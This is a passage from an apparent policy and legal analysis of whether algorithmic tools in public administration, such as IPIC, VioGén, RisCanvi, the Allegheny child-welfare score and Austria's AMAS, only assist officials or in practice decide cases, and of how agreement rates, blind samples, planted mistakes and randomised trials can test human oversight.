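The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what immigration enforcement staff should do next about a person, such as preparing to remove them from the country. The tool applies written rules and doesn't use machine learning. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that the wider programme saves staff from searching for the next action or record to consider, according to *IC-304527-Q0F2*, the ICO's decision notice on a freedom of information request.

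Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the ICO about IPIC in August 2025, relying largely on training manuals that the Home Office had disclosed with many redactions. The group says that under every set of rules in the tool, officials must enter an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. An official who rejects a recommendation must also make sure the case doesn't return with the same one.

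An official may only need to pick a reason from a menu to explain a rejection. The Home Office's evaluation of IPIC, which Privacy International quotes, refers to a list of rejection reasons and found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often. The disclosed material supports the claim that rejecting an output takes more effort than accepting it, but it doesn't establish that every rejection needs a reasoned defence or show whether the extra effort takes seconds or minutes.

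Several sets of rules also give officials longer to change their rejection of a recommendation than their acceptance of one. Privacy International treats this as another nudge towards accepting. The effect on mistakes seems more serious, because an official has less time to correct a wrongly accepted recommendation to start removal than a wrongly rejected one.

The evaluation found that staff accepted more recommendations than under earlier systems. The nudges could explain this, but so could better recommendations. In the Home Office's favour, the manuals tell officials to accept recommendations only where appropriate and to check other databases first. Privacy International objects that the manuals don't explain which information to examine or how to weigh it. In a statement that Privacy International published, lawyers for some of the people affected said that officials sometimes accept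 recommendations without giving reasons, as we'd expect if the software doesn't prompt officials for them.

The same complaint covers a second tool, used to review the GPS tags that some people on immigration bail must wear. This tool could recommend keeping an ankle tag or switching to a handheld tracker, but it could not recommend ending the tracking. The training materials told officials to consider whether tracking was proportionate at all, yet the forms contained no standard text for stopping it. Quality checkers could send back a decision to remove an ankle tag, whereas a decision to keep one apparently led only to a feedback report. An official can disagree with the tool's choice of device but has no easy way to record that neither device is justified. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023, though Privacy International has a Home Office letter from May 2024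 that mentions an automated recommendation.

### Whether unequal effort can be justified

Agencies have a reasonable argument for requiring officials to explain their decisions only when they override the output. If officials treat similar claims differently, a claimant's income depends partly on who opens the file. Nevada DETR defends its tool on grounds of consistency and expects it to produce more equitable rulings. Officials may also override selectively, for claimants they like. Having to explain an override makes them pause and leaves a record that a supervisor can check for patterns.

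But the requirement discourages good overrides as well as biased ones. Suppose that, with no explanation required, the five welfare officials would correctly lift 400 of the month's 600 mistaken suspensions and wrongly lift 200 others out of favouritism. That makes 400 errors, counting the 200 mistaken suspensions they miss. If the requirement deters a share *g* of the good overrides and a share *b* of the biased ones, the number of errors becomes

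200 + 400*g* + 200(1 − *b*) = 400 + 400*g* − 200*b*.

The requirement reduces errors only if *b* is more than twice *g*. If it deters three-quarters of the biased overrides and a quarter of the good ones, errors fall to 350. If it deters half of each, they rise to 500. At 7.5 minutes a file, the rise seems more likely, because the main deterrent is lost time, which affects fair and biased officials alike. The agency's argument would be stronger if officials had more time per file.

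The rule also catches bias only when an official overrides the model. An official who distrusts a group of claimants can confirm every flag against them without having to explain why or leaving anything for a supervisor to find. The consistency argument has a similar weakness. If the model flags every fruit picker whose income rises in summer, officials who always follow it will make the same mistake with each of them.

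A better rule would require reasons for the outcome that harms the person, whether or not the official agrees with the algorithm. Home Office staff would then explain why they accepted a recommendation to remove someone, and welfare officials would explain why they confirmed a suspension. (The withdrawn British visa tool did the opposite, since caseworkers had to justify approving a red application.)

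This would also take time. A welfare official who confirmed 54 of the day's 60 flags and spent one minute explaining each confirmation would have 6.6 minutes per file for everything else. Unless the agency hired more staff or flagged fewer claims, officials would probably paste the same sentence into many of their explanations.

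## The empirical test: what officials do with the output

Last month the five welfare officials upheld 5,820 of the model's 6,000 flags and lifted the other 180 suspensions, an agreement rate of 97%. That rate could mean that the model is accurate, as the agency could argue, or that nobody checks the flags, as a claimant's lawyer could argue.

Finding out which is right usually requires a test, because the agency's ordinary records contain only decisions that officials made after seeing a flag.

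### What an agreement rate can show

An agreement rate is more useful when we know how often the output is wrong. Suppose a share *e* of flags is mistaken and officials lift a smaller share *q* of the suspensions. Then at least *e* − *q* of the flagged claimants stay wrongly suspended, even if officials lift only mistaken suspensions. If 10% of flags are mistaken, as in the earlier examples, and officials lift 3% of suspensions, at least 7% of flagged claimants, or 420 people a month, stay wrongly suspended. If only 2% of flags were mistaken, officials could catch every mistake and still have the same 97% agreement rate.

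The agency may not know *e*. It could estimate *e* by counting successful appeals, but the estimate would probably be too low because some people who wrongly lose a payment never appeal.

An overall agreement rate also doesn't show which cases officials disagree about. Suppose 5,700 of the flags are obviously right and the officials lift 180 of the other 300. Their agreement rate is still 97%, but they are overriding the model in 60% of the cases that need judgment.

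### Three figures from Poland, Catalonia and Spain

Writers on public algorithms often cite three very high agreement rates. All three have a traceable source, but they measure different things.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles (Sztandar-Sztanderska 2020, *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*). The third profile, which covered about a third of them, shut people out of most support. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska trace the usual figure for overrides to the labour ministry, whose data show that counsellors changed the automatic profile in 0.58% of cases. The same data show that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Both figures can be true because a counsellor with the average caseload of 234 people would change only one or two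 profiles at a rate of 0.58%.

Counsellors had reasons not to make more changes. They had to type a justification for each one, and they saw a warning that the software recorded every change. They also had little time, as interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014.

But counsellors could influence the profile before the software produced it. They entered the answers to 16 of the tool's 24 questions, choosing from lists that the unemployed person couldn't see. Homelessness wasn't on the list of obstacles to work, so one counsellor recorded it as "too much competition" or as poor job-seeking skills, depending on the person. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A counsellor who picks answers to get a particular profile never needs to override it, so the log records the case as agreement.

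The high agreement rate didn't mean job centres were enthusiastic about profiling either. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of them called it useless in their daily work, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks such as violent reoffending. The magazine *Telos*, citing the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, reports that staff contradicted RisCanvi in 3.2% of 89,638 uses. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan justice official put agreement at 95% or more.

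The newspaper's count of uses is hard to reconcile with *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the system by the data company Dribia. Dribia had records of 174,874 screening and full assessments from 2010 to 2021, almost twice the newspaper's count. The newspaper may have counted only one kind of assessment or a shorter period. Since most assessments produce a low rating, the 3.2% also doesn't measure how often staff disagreed with a high one.

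High ratings deserved some scepticism. In Dribia's data, about 7% of released prisoners reoffended violently. The full assessment gave a high rating to 28% of those who did and 10% of those who didn't. Out of 1,000 prisoners, about 112 would get a high rating and only 19 of them would reoffend violently. Treatment prompted by the rating may have kept some of the other 93 from doing so. Staff might not have done better alone, since Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient.

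Dribia recommended a new machine-learning model, or at least new thresholds. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025).

The Spanish figure concerns VioGén, which estimates the risk of further violence to women who report abuse by a partner. Police use the score to decide how much protection to give. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona for the claim that police leave the score unchanged 95% of the time. Officials gave the same figure ten years later in a *New York Times* report, which The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either police behaviour hardly changed in a decade or people kept repeating an old number.

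Eticas also restates the figure as 95% of officers choosing not to alter the score, which would be a different statistic. The Polish data show that many staff can have altered a profile even when few profiles are altered.

The VioGén rate has another flaw. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reports that officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high therefore has to leave it unchanged, which also looks like agreement.

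Accepting a low score is usually reasonable. Martínez Garay describes a 2016 study of 407 cases. VioGén found no appreciable risk in 211 of them, and only three of those 211 led to a new complaint within three months. But the rare mistakes can be fatal. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. Spain introduced a successor, VioGén 2, in 2025, so the 95% figure shouldn't be taken to describe current practice.

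### Deciding files without the flag

A better test has officials decide flagged claims without knowing that the model flagged them. The welfare agency draws 300 flagged claims at random, removes every trace of the flag and mixes them with 300 unflagged claims, so that officials can't assume every file was flagged. They work at their usual pace, so the exercise takes the team two days. Their decisions don't take effect, and the real claims go through the normal process.

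The officials choose to suspend 210 of the 300 flagged claims, or 70%. The 95% interval is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 300) ≈ 0.70 ± 0.05,

or about 65% to 75%. When they can see the flag, they suspend 97%. The gap of 27 percentage points corresponds to about 1,620 claimants a month, or between roughly 1,300 and 1,900 allowing for the size of the sample. These people lose their payments because an official saw a flag. The true number may be higher, since the flag could also have led officials to lift a few suspensions that they would otherwise have imposed, and these would partly cancel out in the totals.

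This is good evidence that the model determines the outcome of many cases, but not that the officials' own judgment is better. If 10% of flags are mistaken, officials who lift 30% of suspensions must be wrong about at least 20% of the flagged claims, or 1,200 a month. With the flag visible, they lift only 180. At worst, all 180 of those flags were correct and all 600 mistaken ones stand, for a total of 780 errors. On these numbers, claimants as a group get more accurate decisions when officials follow the model, even though following it makes the model look more substitutive.

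The blind sample also does not show how officials ordinarily handle the 70% of claims they would have suspended anyway. They might study those claims and agree with the model, or confirm the suspensions without reading the claims.

Finally, only five officials decided these files. The interval accounts for chance in which 300 files were drawn, but not for how a different team would have decided them. Splitting the sample gives 60 flagged files per official, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points each. That is enough to detect whether two officials decide very differently from the other three, but not to rank all five.

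### Planting mistakes in the queue

An agency can test how officials ordinarily behave by adding files with known mistakes to the live queue. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The welfare agency writes 100 fictional claims and attaches a wrong flag to each. In one, the model has counted the wages of another person with the same name, and a letter in the file explains the mix-up. The officials know the agency runs such tests, but not which files are fictional.

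They catch 12 of the 100. With a sample of this size, the true rate for mistakes like these could plausibly be between 7% and 20%.

If real mistakes are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the officials catch about 72 of the month's 600 and miss 528. But they lift 180 suspensions in total, so about 108 of those suspensions must have been correct. The missed mistakes and the wrongly lifted suspensions add up to about 636 errors, compared with 600 if the officials confirmed everything. The review would do a little harm if wrongly stopping a payment and wrongly continuing one count equally.

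That conclusion is shaky because the officials break even if they catch 15% of real mistakes, which is well within the plausible range. If they caught 20%, they would make 540 errors. The finding that they miss most mistakes of this kind is much better supported.

The test doesn't show why officials miss the mistakes. The agency could give the same 100 files, without flags, to officials who have 25 minutes for each. If those officials also missed most of the mistakes, the planted evidence was probably too obscure. If they found 80, the officials in the original test probably missed them because of the flag or the lack of time. A further test with flags and 25 minutes per file would separate these two causes.

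Whoever writes the fictional files can also bias the result, because an agency that wants to pass will plant obvious mistakes and a critic will plant subtle ones. One safeguard is to copy mistakes that successful appeals have exposed. The researcher Ben Green wants agencies to have evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a tool, and a trial with planted mistakes could provide some of that evidence.

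### Randomising who sees the output

Unlike blind samples and fictional files, a randomised trial in live cases can show what happens to people after a decision. Kosuke Imai and colleagues describe one from Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). To their knowledge, it was the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

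A judge set bail conditions for people after arrest. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates risks such as missing a court date. The judge also saw a recommendation in these cases for either a signature bond, which requires no deposit for release, or cash bail. In the other cases, the judge decided without the scores.

The preliminary data showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how people behaved afterwards. There were hints that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

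In a later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and about 75% when the judge had. Most of that agreement would have happened without the recommendation, so the 75% alone doesn't show that the judge usually followed the algorithm. At the welfare agency, seeing the flag raises agreement from 70% to 97%.

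The analysis also deals with a problem that affects most studies of this kind. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so nobody can count the people whom the judge treated too strictly. Randomisation gets around this. Let *b* be the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Apart from chance, *b* is the same whether or not the judge sees the scores. Let *L*₁ be the share who get a signature bond and behave well when the judge sees the scores, and *L*₀ the same share when the judge doesn't. Both are observable. The share treated too strictly is *b* − *L*₁ with the scores and *b* − *L*₀ without them, and the difference is

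(*b* − *L*₁) − (*b* − *L*₀) = *L*₀ − *L*₁.

The unknown *b* cancels out. If *L* is 60% without the scores and 58% with them, the scores have led the judge to treat an extra 2% of people too strictly. This assumes that showing the judge the scores affects people's behaviour only through the bail decision.

By this method, the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the recommendation, or in a later version of the analysis with a large language model, would have made the decisions worse. One caveat is that a cash bail order doesn't always keep someone in jail. Another is that a judge who sees scores in half the cases may learn which factors the algorithm uses and apply them in the other half, which would make the measured effect too small.

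To measure how much asylum caseworkers rely on language models, the UK Home Office would need to assign cases at random and let some faulty summaries through, with somebody else checking every result before it took effect. Its pilots of asylum interview summaries fell short of this.

### A software fault in Pittsburgh

Errors sometimes reach officials by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled a case a mandatory investigation when the predicted risk of the child's removal from home was high enough, and workers then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

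A fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in a dataset of 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

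The Pittsburgh workers used their own judgment. They rejected a third of the mandatory labels even though each rejection required a supervisor's approval, whereas Polish counsellors, who had to write a justification, rejected almost no profiles. The Pittsburgh workers had heard the call, could open the underlying records, which still held the correct information, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but they can't tell from their data how much.

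The 57% is hard to interpret because some of the families with mistaken labels would have needed an investigation anyway. A label was mistaken if the model, working properly, wouldn't have applied it, but the child could still have been unsafe. We also don't know how many of these families the workers would have investigated without the label.

The workers may also have been less skilled at detecting errors than they appeared. Some scores differed because the records had changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the perpetrator. A worker who already suspected this from the call would seem to have detected an error in the score. The researchers consider such changes less important than the software fault.

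A before-and-after comparison shows that the tool influenced decisions. Before the tool existed, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have met the mandatory threshold, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They investigated around 45% of all calls in both periods, so the tool mainly changed which families they visited.

### Whether people defer more to machines

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first two samples, of 605 and 904 people, or in the third, of 1,345 civil servants.

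This is evidence against special deference to machines, but it matters less for classifying the model as augmentative or substitutive. Even if the welfare officials would defer just as readily to a note from a senior colleague, the model's output still determines the outcome of the case.

Participants in the second experiment also showed selective adherence. They were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, but they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually alert to discrimination. It would therefore be risky to assume that officials in general don't adhere selectively.

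An experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre was less encouraging about human oversight. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for simulated hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The European Commission, which published the results in 2025, reported that both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. The professionals therefore passed on much of the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have noticed the discrimination but not thought it was their job to correct it.

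HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a 2025 University of Washington experiment in which people chose between job candidates with simulated advice from language models. They tended to reproduce the racial bias in the recommendations. Bias fell by 13% when they first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations. The 528 participants weren't officials and their choices didn't affect real applicants, so the study is better evidence that human reviewers can adopt the bias in the advice they receive than of how much they would do so in a benefits office.

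Officials' own accounts are more favourable. Thea Snow interviewed front-line public servants for a 2021 study, *From satisficing to artificing*, and found that most combined the algorithm with their own judgment. Ignoring the tool was less common, and deferring to it was rare. Interviews can show why officials distrust a tool or how they work around it, but they are weak evidence about deference. Officials may not realise they are deferring, and those who do have an obvious reason not to tell a researcher.

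These studies don't yield a typical rate of deference that a court or an agency could apply to an untested system. The Pittsburgh workers resisted many wrong scores, the Wisconsin judge barely responded to the recommendations, and the professionals in the EU experiment followed biased advice as readily as fair advice. Their tasks, the time they had and the other evidence available to them differed. A claimant can cite the studies to show that careless review is a real possibility, and an agency can cite them to show that it isn't inevitable, but finding out whether it happens in a particular office requires evidence from that office.

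### Whether officials follow a tool more over time

Many people worry about drift, in which officials check a tool carefully when it is new and follow it more as they get used to it. This is plausible, because an official who has checked 500 flags and found no errors will probably check the next one less closely.

There is little direct evidence of what officials do with the output. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early years, told ABC News that police officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust its results. But this is an insider's impression, and officers who distrusted the tool may have moved to other work.

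Other evidence suggests that officials do not always defer more to a tool over time. In Pittsburgh, investigations of the highest-risk cases jumped in the month the tool was introduced and stayed higher, with no sign of a steady climb over the next year and a half. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed their bail decisions after a law required them to consider a risk score, then gradually returned to their old habits. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after watching it repeat a mistake. Drift towards a tool may therefore be most likely where officials rarely find out that it was wrong. At the welfare agency, for example, an official who confirms a mistaken flag may never hear about the claim again.

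Staff turnover can also make an office defer more to an algorithm, even if no official changes their habits. The Pittsburgh workers had made these decisions for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would be as good at questioning the score. If the welfare agency replaced its five officials one by one, it could end up with a team that had never decided a claim without a flag.

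Suppose the agency's agreement rate was 93% a year ago and is 97% now. The officials may have become less careful, or the model may have improved. Repeating the blind test would help show which, but with a sample of 300 flagged files each year, the measured change has a margin of error of about seven points, which is too wide to explain a four-point rise. To cut the margin to three points, the agency would need about 1,800 flagged files each year. Reviewing those files, with an equal number of unflagged ones mixed in, would take the whole team 12 days.

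Even a sample that large could mislead if the officials had come to suspect the kinds of claims the model flags. They would then suspend more claims in the blind test too, which would shrink the gap between blind and ordinary decisions and make them appear to rely on the model less than they do.

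## Combining the four tests and keeping the classification current

For the decision to confirm or lift a suspension, the welfare agency passes the formal test, partly passes the informational test and fails the procedural test. It also fails the empirical test because its officials miss most planted mistakes and suspend far more claims when they can see the flag. Someone must still combine these four results into one label.

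### Three rules for mixed results

The strictest rule counts a system as augmentative only if it passes all four tests. A majority rule requires at least three passes. A weighted score gives each result a value *r* (1 for a pass, 0.5 for a partial pass and 0 for a fail), multiplies it by a weight *w*, and adds up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + *w*₄*r*₄

The weights add up to 1, and the system is augmentative if *S* is at least 0.5.

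The welfare agency's model is substitutive under the first two rules and under an equally weighted score, where *S* = 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. But suppose the agency's lawyers argue that legal authority matters most and set the weights at 0.4 for the formal test, 0.3 for the informational test and 0.15 for each of the other two. Then *S* = 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, and the model is augmentative although nothing in the office has changed.

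To compare the rules' errors, imagine 100 systems that really are augmentative and 100 that really are substitutive. As in the earlier illustration, all the augmentative systems and 80 of the substitutive ones pass the formal test. Suppose that augmentative systems pass each of the other tests 90% of the time. Substitutive ones pass the informational test 50% of the time, the procedural test 40% and the empirical test 10%. If the results are independent of each other, the rules make these mistakes:

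| Rule | Augmentative systems labelled substitutive | Substitutive systems labelled augmentative |
|---|---|---|
| All four passes | 27 | 2 |
| At least three passes | 3 | 20 |
| The lawyers' weighted score | 0 | 59 |

The majority rule produces the fewest errors overall, but most of those errors favour the agency. Which rule is better depends partly on whether it is worse to deny claimants safeguards they need or to give them unnecessary ones.

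An agency could game each rule in a different way. Under the majority rule, it would pass the three easiest tests and ignore the fourth. The welfare agency, for example, could print reasons and error figures beside each flag, raise the model's threshold until officials had time to read every file, and never check whether they did. With a weighted score, the agency would argue about the weights. The all-four rule doesn't allow trade-offs, so the agency would try to make the individual tests easier, perhaps by planting obvious mistakes or excluding difficult claims.

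The one good use of a weighted score is to help an inspector decide which systems to examine first, for example when there are 50 systems and time for only ten.

### Whether judgment is possible and whether it occurs

Of the 20 substitutive systems that get past the majority rule, 14 fail only the empirical test. Their officials have the authority, information and time to judge each case, but they don't do so. Counting passes hides this because it treats the four tests as interchangeable. The formal, informational and procedural tests show whether officials can judge independently, and the empirical test shows whether they do, so passing the first three can't make up for failing the fourth.

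It therefore makes sense to apply the tests in order. A clear failure on any of the first three is usually enough to label a system substitutive. If the system passes all three, fully or partly, the label depends on the empirical test. A partial pass doesn't settle the label because it means judgment is harder but still possible.

This gives nearly the same labels as the all-four rule but handles conflicting results better. The child welfare workers in Pittsburgh rejected a third of the mandatory labels, even though needing a supervisor's approval to do so counts against their office on the procedural test. Good evidence that judgment occurs should prompt a second look at the test that seemed to rule it out. If the welfare officials had caught 80 of the planted mistakes at 7.5 minutes a file, a careful review probably wouldn't need 25 minutes.

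The other three tests are useful even though evidence that officials exercise judgment also shows that they can. An agency can apply these tests before it buys the software, and they are easier to repeat than the empirical test. They also help explain a failure. If officials miss most mistakes and have no time to read, more training probably won't help.

Legal standards require different kinds of evidence. Italy's non-exclusivity principle requires only that a human contribute to the decision and be able to reject the algorithm's result, whereas the ruling in *SCHUFA* depended on what banks did with the scores.

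### The Austrian employment service's algorithm

A five-year dispute in Austria centred on the difference between possible and actual judgment. In 2016 the public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing a system called AMAS to help counsellors assess jobseekers' prospects. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, AMAS used ten characteristics, including age group, gender, health impairments and care duties, to estimate how likely a person was to work a certain number of days within a certain period. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects.

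The group affected what help a jobseeker could get. The AMS planned to give the most support to the middle group (VOL.AT, *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*), because it expected its help to make the most difference there (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco 2025, *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*). People in the low group could use 90–95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training (PPC Land, *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*).

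Counsellors formally made the final assessment. They had to discuss a jobseeker's prospects in an interview, where they could learn about things AMAS ignored, such as motivation, debts and housing. They could overwrite a score but had to give a reason (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024, *Better Together*).

In August 2020 the data protection authority banned AMAS from 1 January 2021, the day its use was due to become compulsory, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority wanted a statute that expressly covered this kind of profiling. It also considered AMAS an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It accepted that internal guidelines gave counsellors the final say, but objected that the guidelines didn't bind the AMS and that nobody could review compliance with them. It couldn't rule out that counsellors would sometimes rely on the score alone, and it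 argued that shorter appointments made this more likely.

The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020 because counsellors made the final decision. It considered the guidelines binding, and these required counsellors to discuss the score, record any disagreement and then decide. The AMS had also trained counsellors not to accept scores without question. The court declined to examine whether they would routinely copy the score anyway, because it saw this as a question about how the AMS supervised its staff, separate from whether the data processing was lawful. Its approach was therefore close to the formal test.

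The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the *SCHUFA* ruling and annulled the lower court's decision two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It accepted that the AMS had a legal basis for processing the data in general. But it held that calculating the score would itself be an automated decision if the score decisively determined a jobseeker's group and so significantly affected that person. Leaving the final decision to the counsellor couldn't prevent this, since the separation between score and decision might be purely formal. Training might show that counsellors didn't rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive.

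The lower court hadn't established how counsellors would use AMAS, so it remained unclear whether the score was decisive. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof wanted to know what else counsellors would consider, how much weight they would give it, and what procedure they would follow with the score. The answers could determine whether AMAS was lawful, because the employment service's governing statute didn't authorise an automated decision of this kind and the lower court hadn't checked for another legal basis. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco read the judgment as having classified AMAS as an automated decision. That seems too strong, because the key passage is conditional and the court sent the case back for the missing facts.

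On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, but this time it considered much more than the counsellors' formal power. As PPC Land reports, the court relied on the interview before every assessment, the explanations counsellors could see for each classification, and a representative in each regional office who could check whether a score was plausible. Counsellors could depart from a score and sometimes had to, and the software couldn't overwrite their corrections. The AMS also tracked corrections so that it could intervene if counsellors accepted scores routinely. The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court found "no indications" that counsellors would treat AMAS as decisive.

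These facts are good evidence that counsellors could judge for themselves, but weak evidence that they would have done so in practice. A system for tracking corrections would have let the AMS find out how often counsellors changed a score, but having the system doesn't show that they changed scores often. PPC Land dates a pilot to the end of 2018, so records of how counsellors used the scores may once have existed, although Schmude and colleagues describe AMAS as never used live. According to VOL.AT, however, the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020. The court was therefore predicting how counsellors would behave, as the authority had done five years earlier.

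The authority could still try an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The AMS doesn't plan to revive the system, so nobody is likely to learn how counsellors would have used it.

Austrian courts now expect findings about the specific decision in each case, as a credit-scoring judgment of 11 June 2026 shows. A customer had asked a credit agency for information about its automated scoring, and the lower court found that scores generally played a decisive part in how the agency's clients treated customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), citing its AMAS ruling, held that this was not enough and that the lower court had to identify a specific decision about this customer and establish whether the score had decisively influenced it.

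That case concerned one person's right to information, so its standard may not apply to a regulator who wants to stop a system before launch. For individual claimants, though, the standard makes records of particular decisions very useful. A welfare claimant could easily identify the suspension, but would find it harder to show that the flag decisively influenced it if the agency logged only "confirmed".

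### A one-page classification record

An agency can reduce such gaps by keeping a short record for each decision point that needs a label. The welfare agency's record for the officials' review might look like this.

| Entry | The agency's record |
|---|---|
| Decision point | An official confirms or lifts a suspension after a flag |
| Cases covered | All 6,000 flags a month |
| Versions in use | Model 3, with its current threshold; staff manual of March 2026 |
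| Formal ground | Pass: the statute, delegation and manual leave the choice to the official |
| Informational ground | Partial: the file contains letters and notes the model doesn't use, but officials see no reasons for the flag and no error figures |
| Procedural ground | Fail: 7.5 minutes per file, when a full reading takes 25 |
| Empirical ground | Fail: officials suspend 70% of flagged claims without seeing the flag and 97% when they see it; they catch 12 of 100 planted mistakes |
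| Label and date | Substitutive, 30 November 2026 |
| Person responsible | The director of benefit decisions |
| Events that force a new test | Model update, staffing cut, rise in agreement rate, new default |

The flag that stops the payment needs its own record, which should say that the flag fails on the formal ground. Otherwise, readers might assume one label covers both decisions.

The director responsible should control staffing and the model's threshold, because changing those is the most direct way to fix the procedural failure. Naming one of the five officials instead would make someone answerable for a workload they didn't set. The director shouldn't also write the fictional claims for the empirical test, because they have an interest in passing it.

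The entry for cases covered makes it harder to improve the result by leaving out difficult files. *The Last Human Gate*, which is about company reviews, warns that excluding hard cases after seeing failures changes the task being evaluated. It also recommends that each decision record identify the policy and the state of the source documents at the time. The welfare agency should keep old classification records when it writes new ones, because a claimant appealing a March suspension needs the record that applied then.

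### Events that force a new test

A classification describes a particular model and office, so a change in either can make it outdated. The type of change determines which of the four tests it affects.

| Event | What to do again |
|---|---|
| The agency updates the model or moves its threshold | Informational, procedural and empirical tests |
| Staff cuts or extra flags reduce the time per file | Procedural and empirical tests |
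| The agreement rate rises by one percentage point | Empirical test |
| The default changes, for example so that payments continue until an official confirms the flag | The map of decision points, then all four tests |

A new statute or delegation would also require a new formal test.

One percentage point is a reasonable trigger for an office that handles 6,000 flags a month. At an agreement rate of about 97%, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than 0.6 points from one month to another. A rise to 98% would mean that officials had lifted 120 suspensions instead of 180. The rise justifies retesting the system, but it isn't enough to reclassify it, because the model might have improved.

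The agency should compare each month's rate with the rate at the last full test. If it compared each month only with the month before, a rate that rose by 0.1 percentage points a month would go from 97% to 98.2% in a year without triggering a test. Small model updates can add up in the same way.

### Testing again with 20 officials

Suppose the welfare agency hires 15 more officials. Each of the 20 now handles 300 flags a month, or 15 per working day, which leaves 30 minutes per file. An official who lifts two suspensions a day and spends ten minutes explaining each still has almost 29 minutes per file. That is enough for the 25-minute reading, so the agency passes the procedural test, though lifting a suspension still takes more work than confirming one.

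The margin is fairly small. With 17 officials at work, the average would be 25.5 minutes, and the explanations would push it below 25. The record should therefore require a new test if the team falls below 18 officials.

The old empirical results don't carry over, because they come from five hurried people, and most of the new team didn't take part. The entry for that ground should now read "not tested", and the director can't yet change the label to augmentative. The agency writes 100 new fictional claims, in case staff remember the old ones, and sets the pass mark before anyone sees the results. If the officials catch 80 of the mistakes, lack of time was probably the main problem. If they catch 15, the model is still substitutive, even though the agency is paying 15 more salaries.

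## Who should have to prove that a system only assists

The welfare agency's record for its enlarged team now reads "not tested" on the empirical ground. Until somebody runs a new test, nobody knows whether the 20 officials judge the claims themselves or follow the model. Claimants will appeal in the meantime, and whoever hears an appeal will have to assume one or the other.

### Three rules that decide a doubtful case

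Suppose a claimant alleges that an official confirmed a suspension without reading the file, and the agency's log contains only "confirmed, 10:42". The result depends on three separate rules that people often call by one name, "the burden of proof".

One burden is the burden of production, the duty to present evidence. If it falls on the claimant, the appeal fails immediately, because the claimant has only the agency's letter. If it falls on the agency, a timestamp probably isn't enough, and the agency will have to produce notes or test results.

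The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. For example, the agency might show only that the official had the file open for six minutes, which is long enough to read a short file but not a long one.

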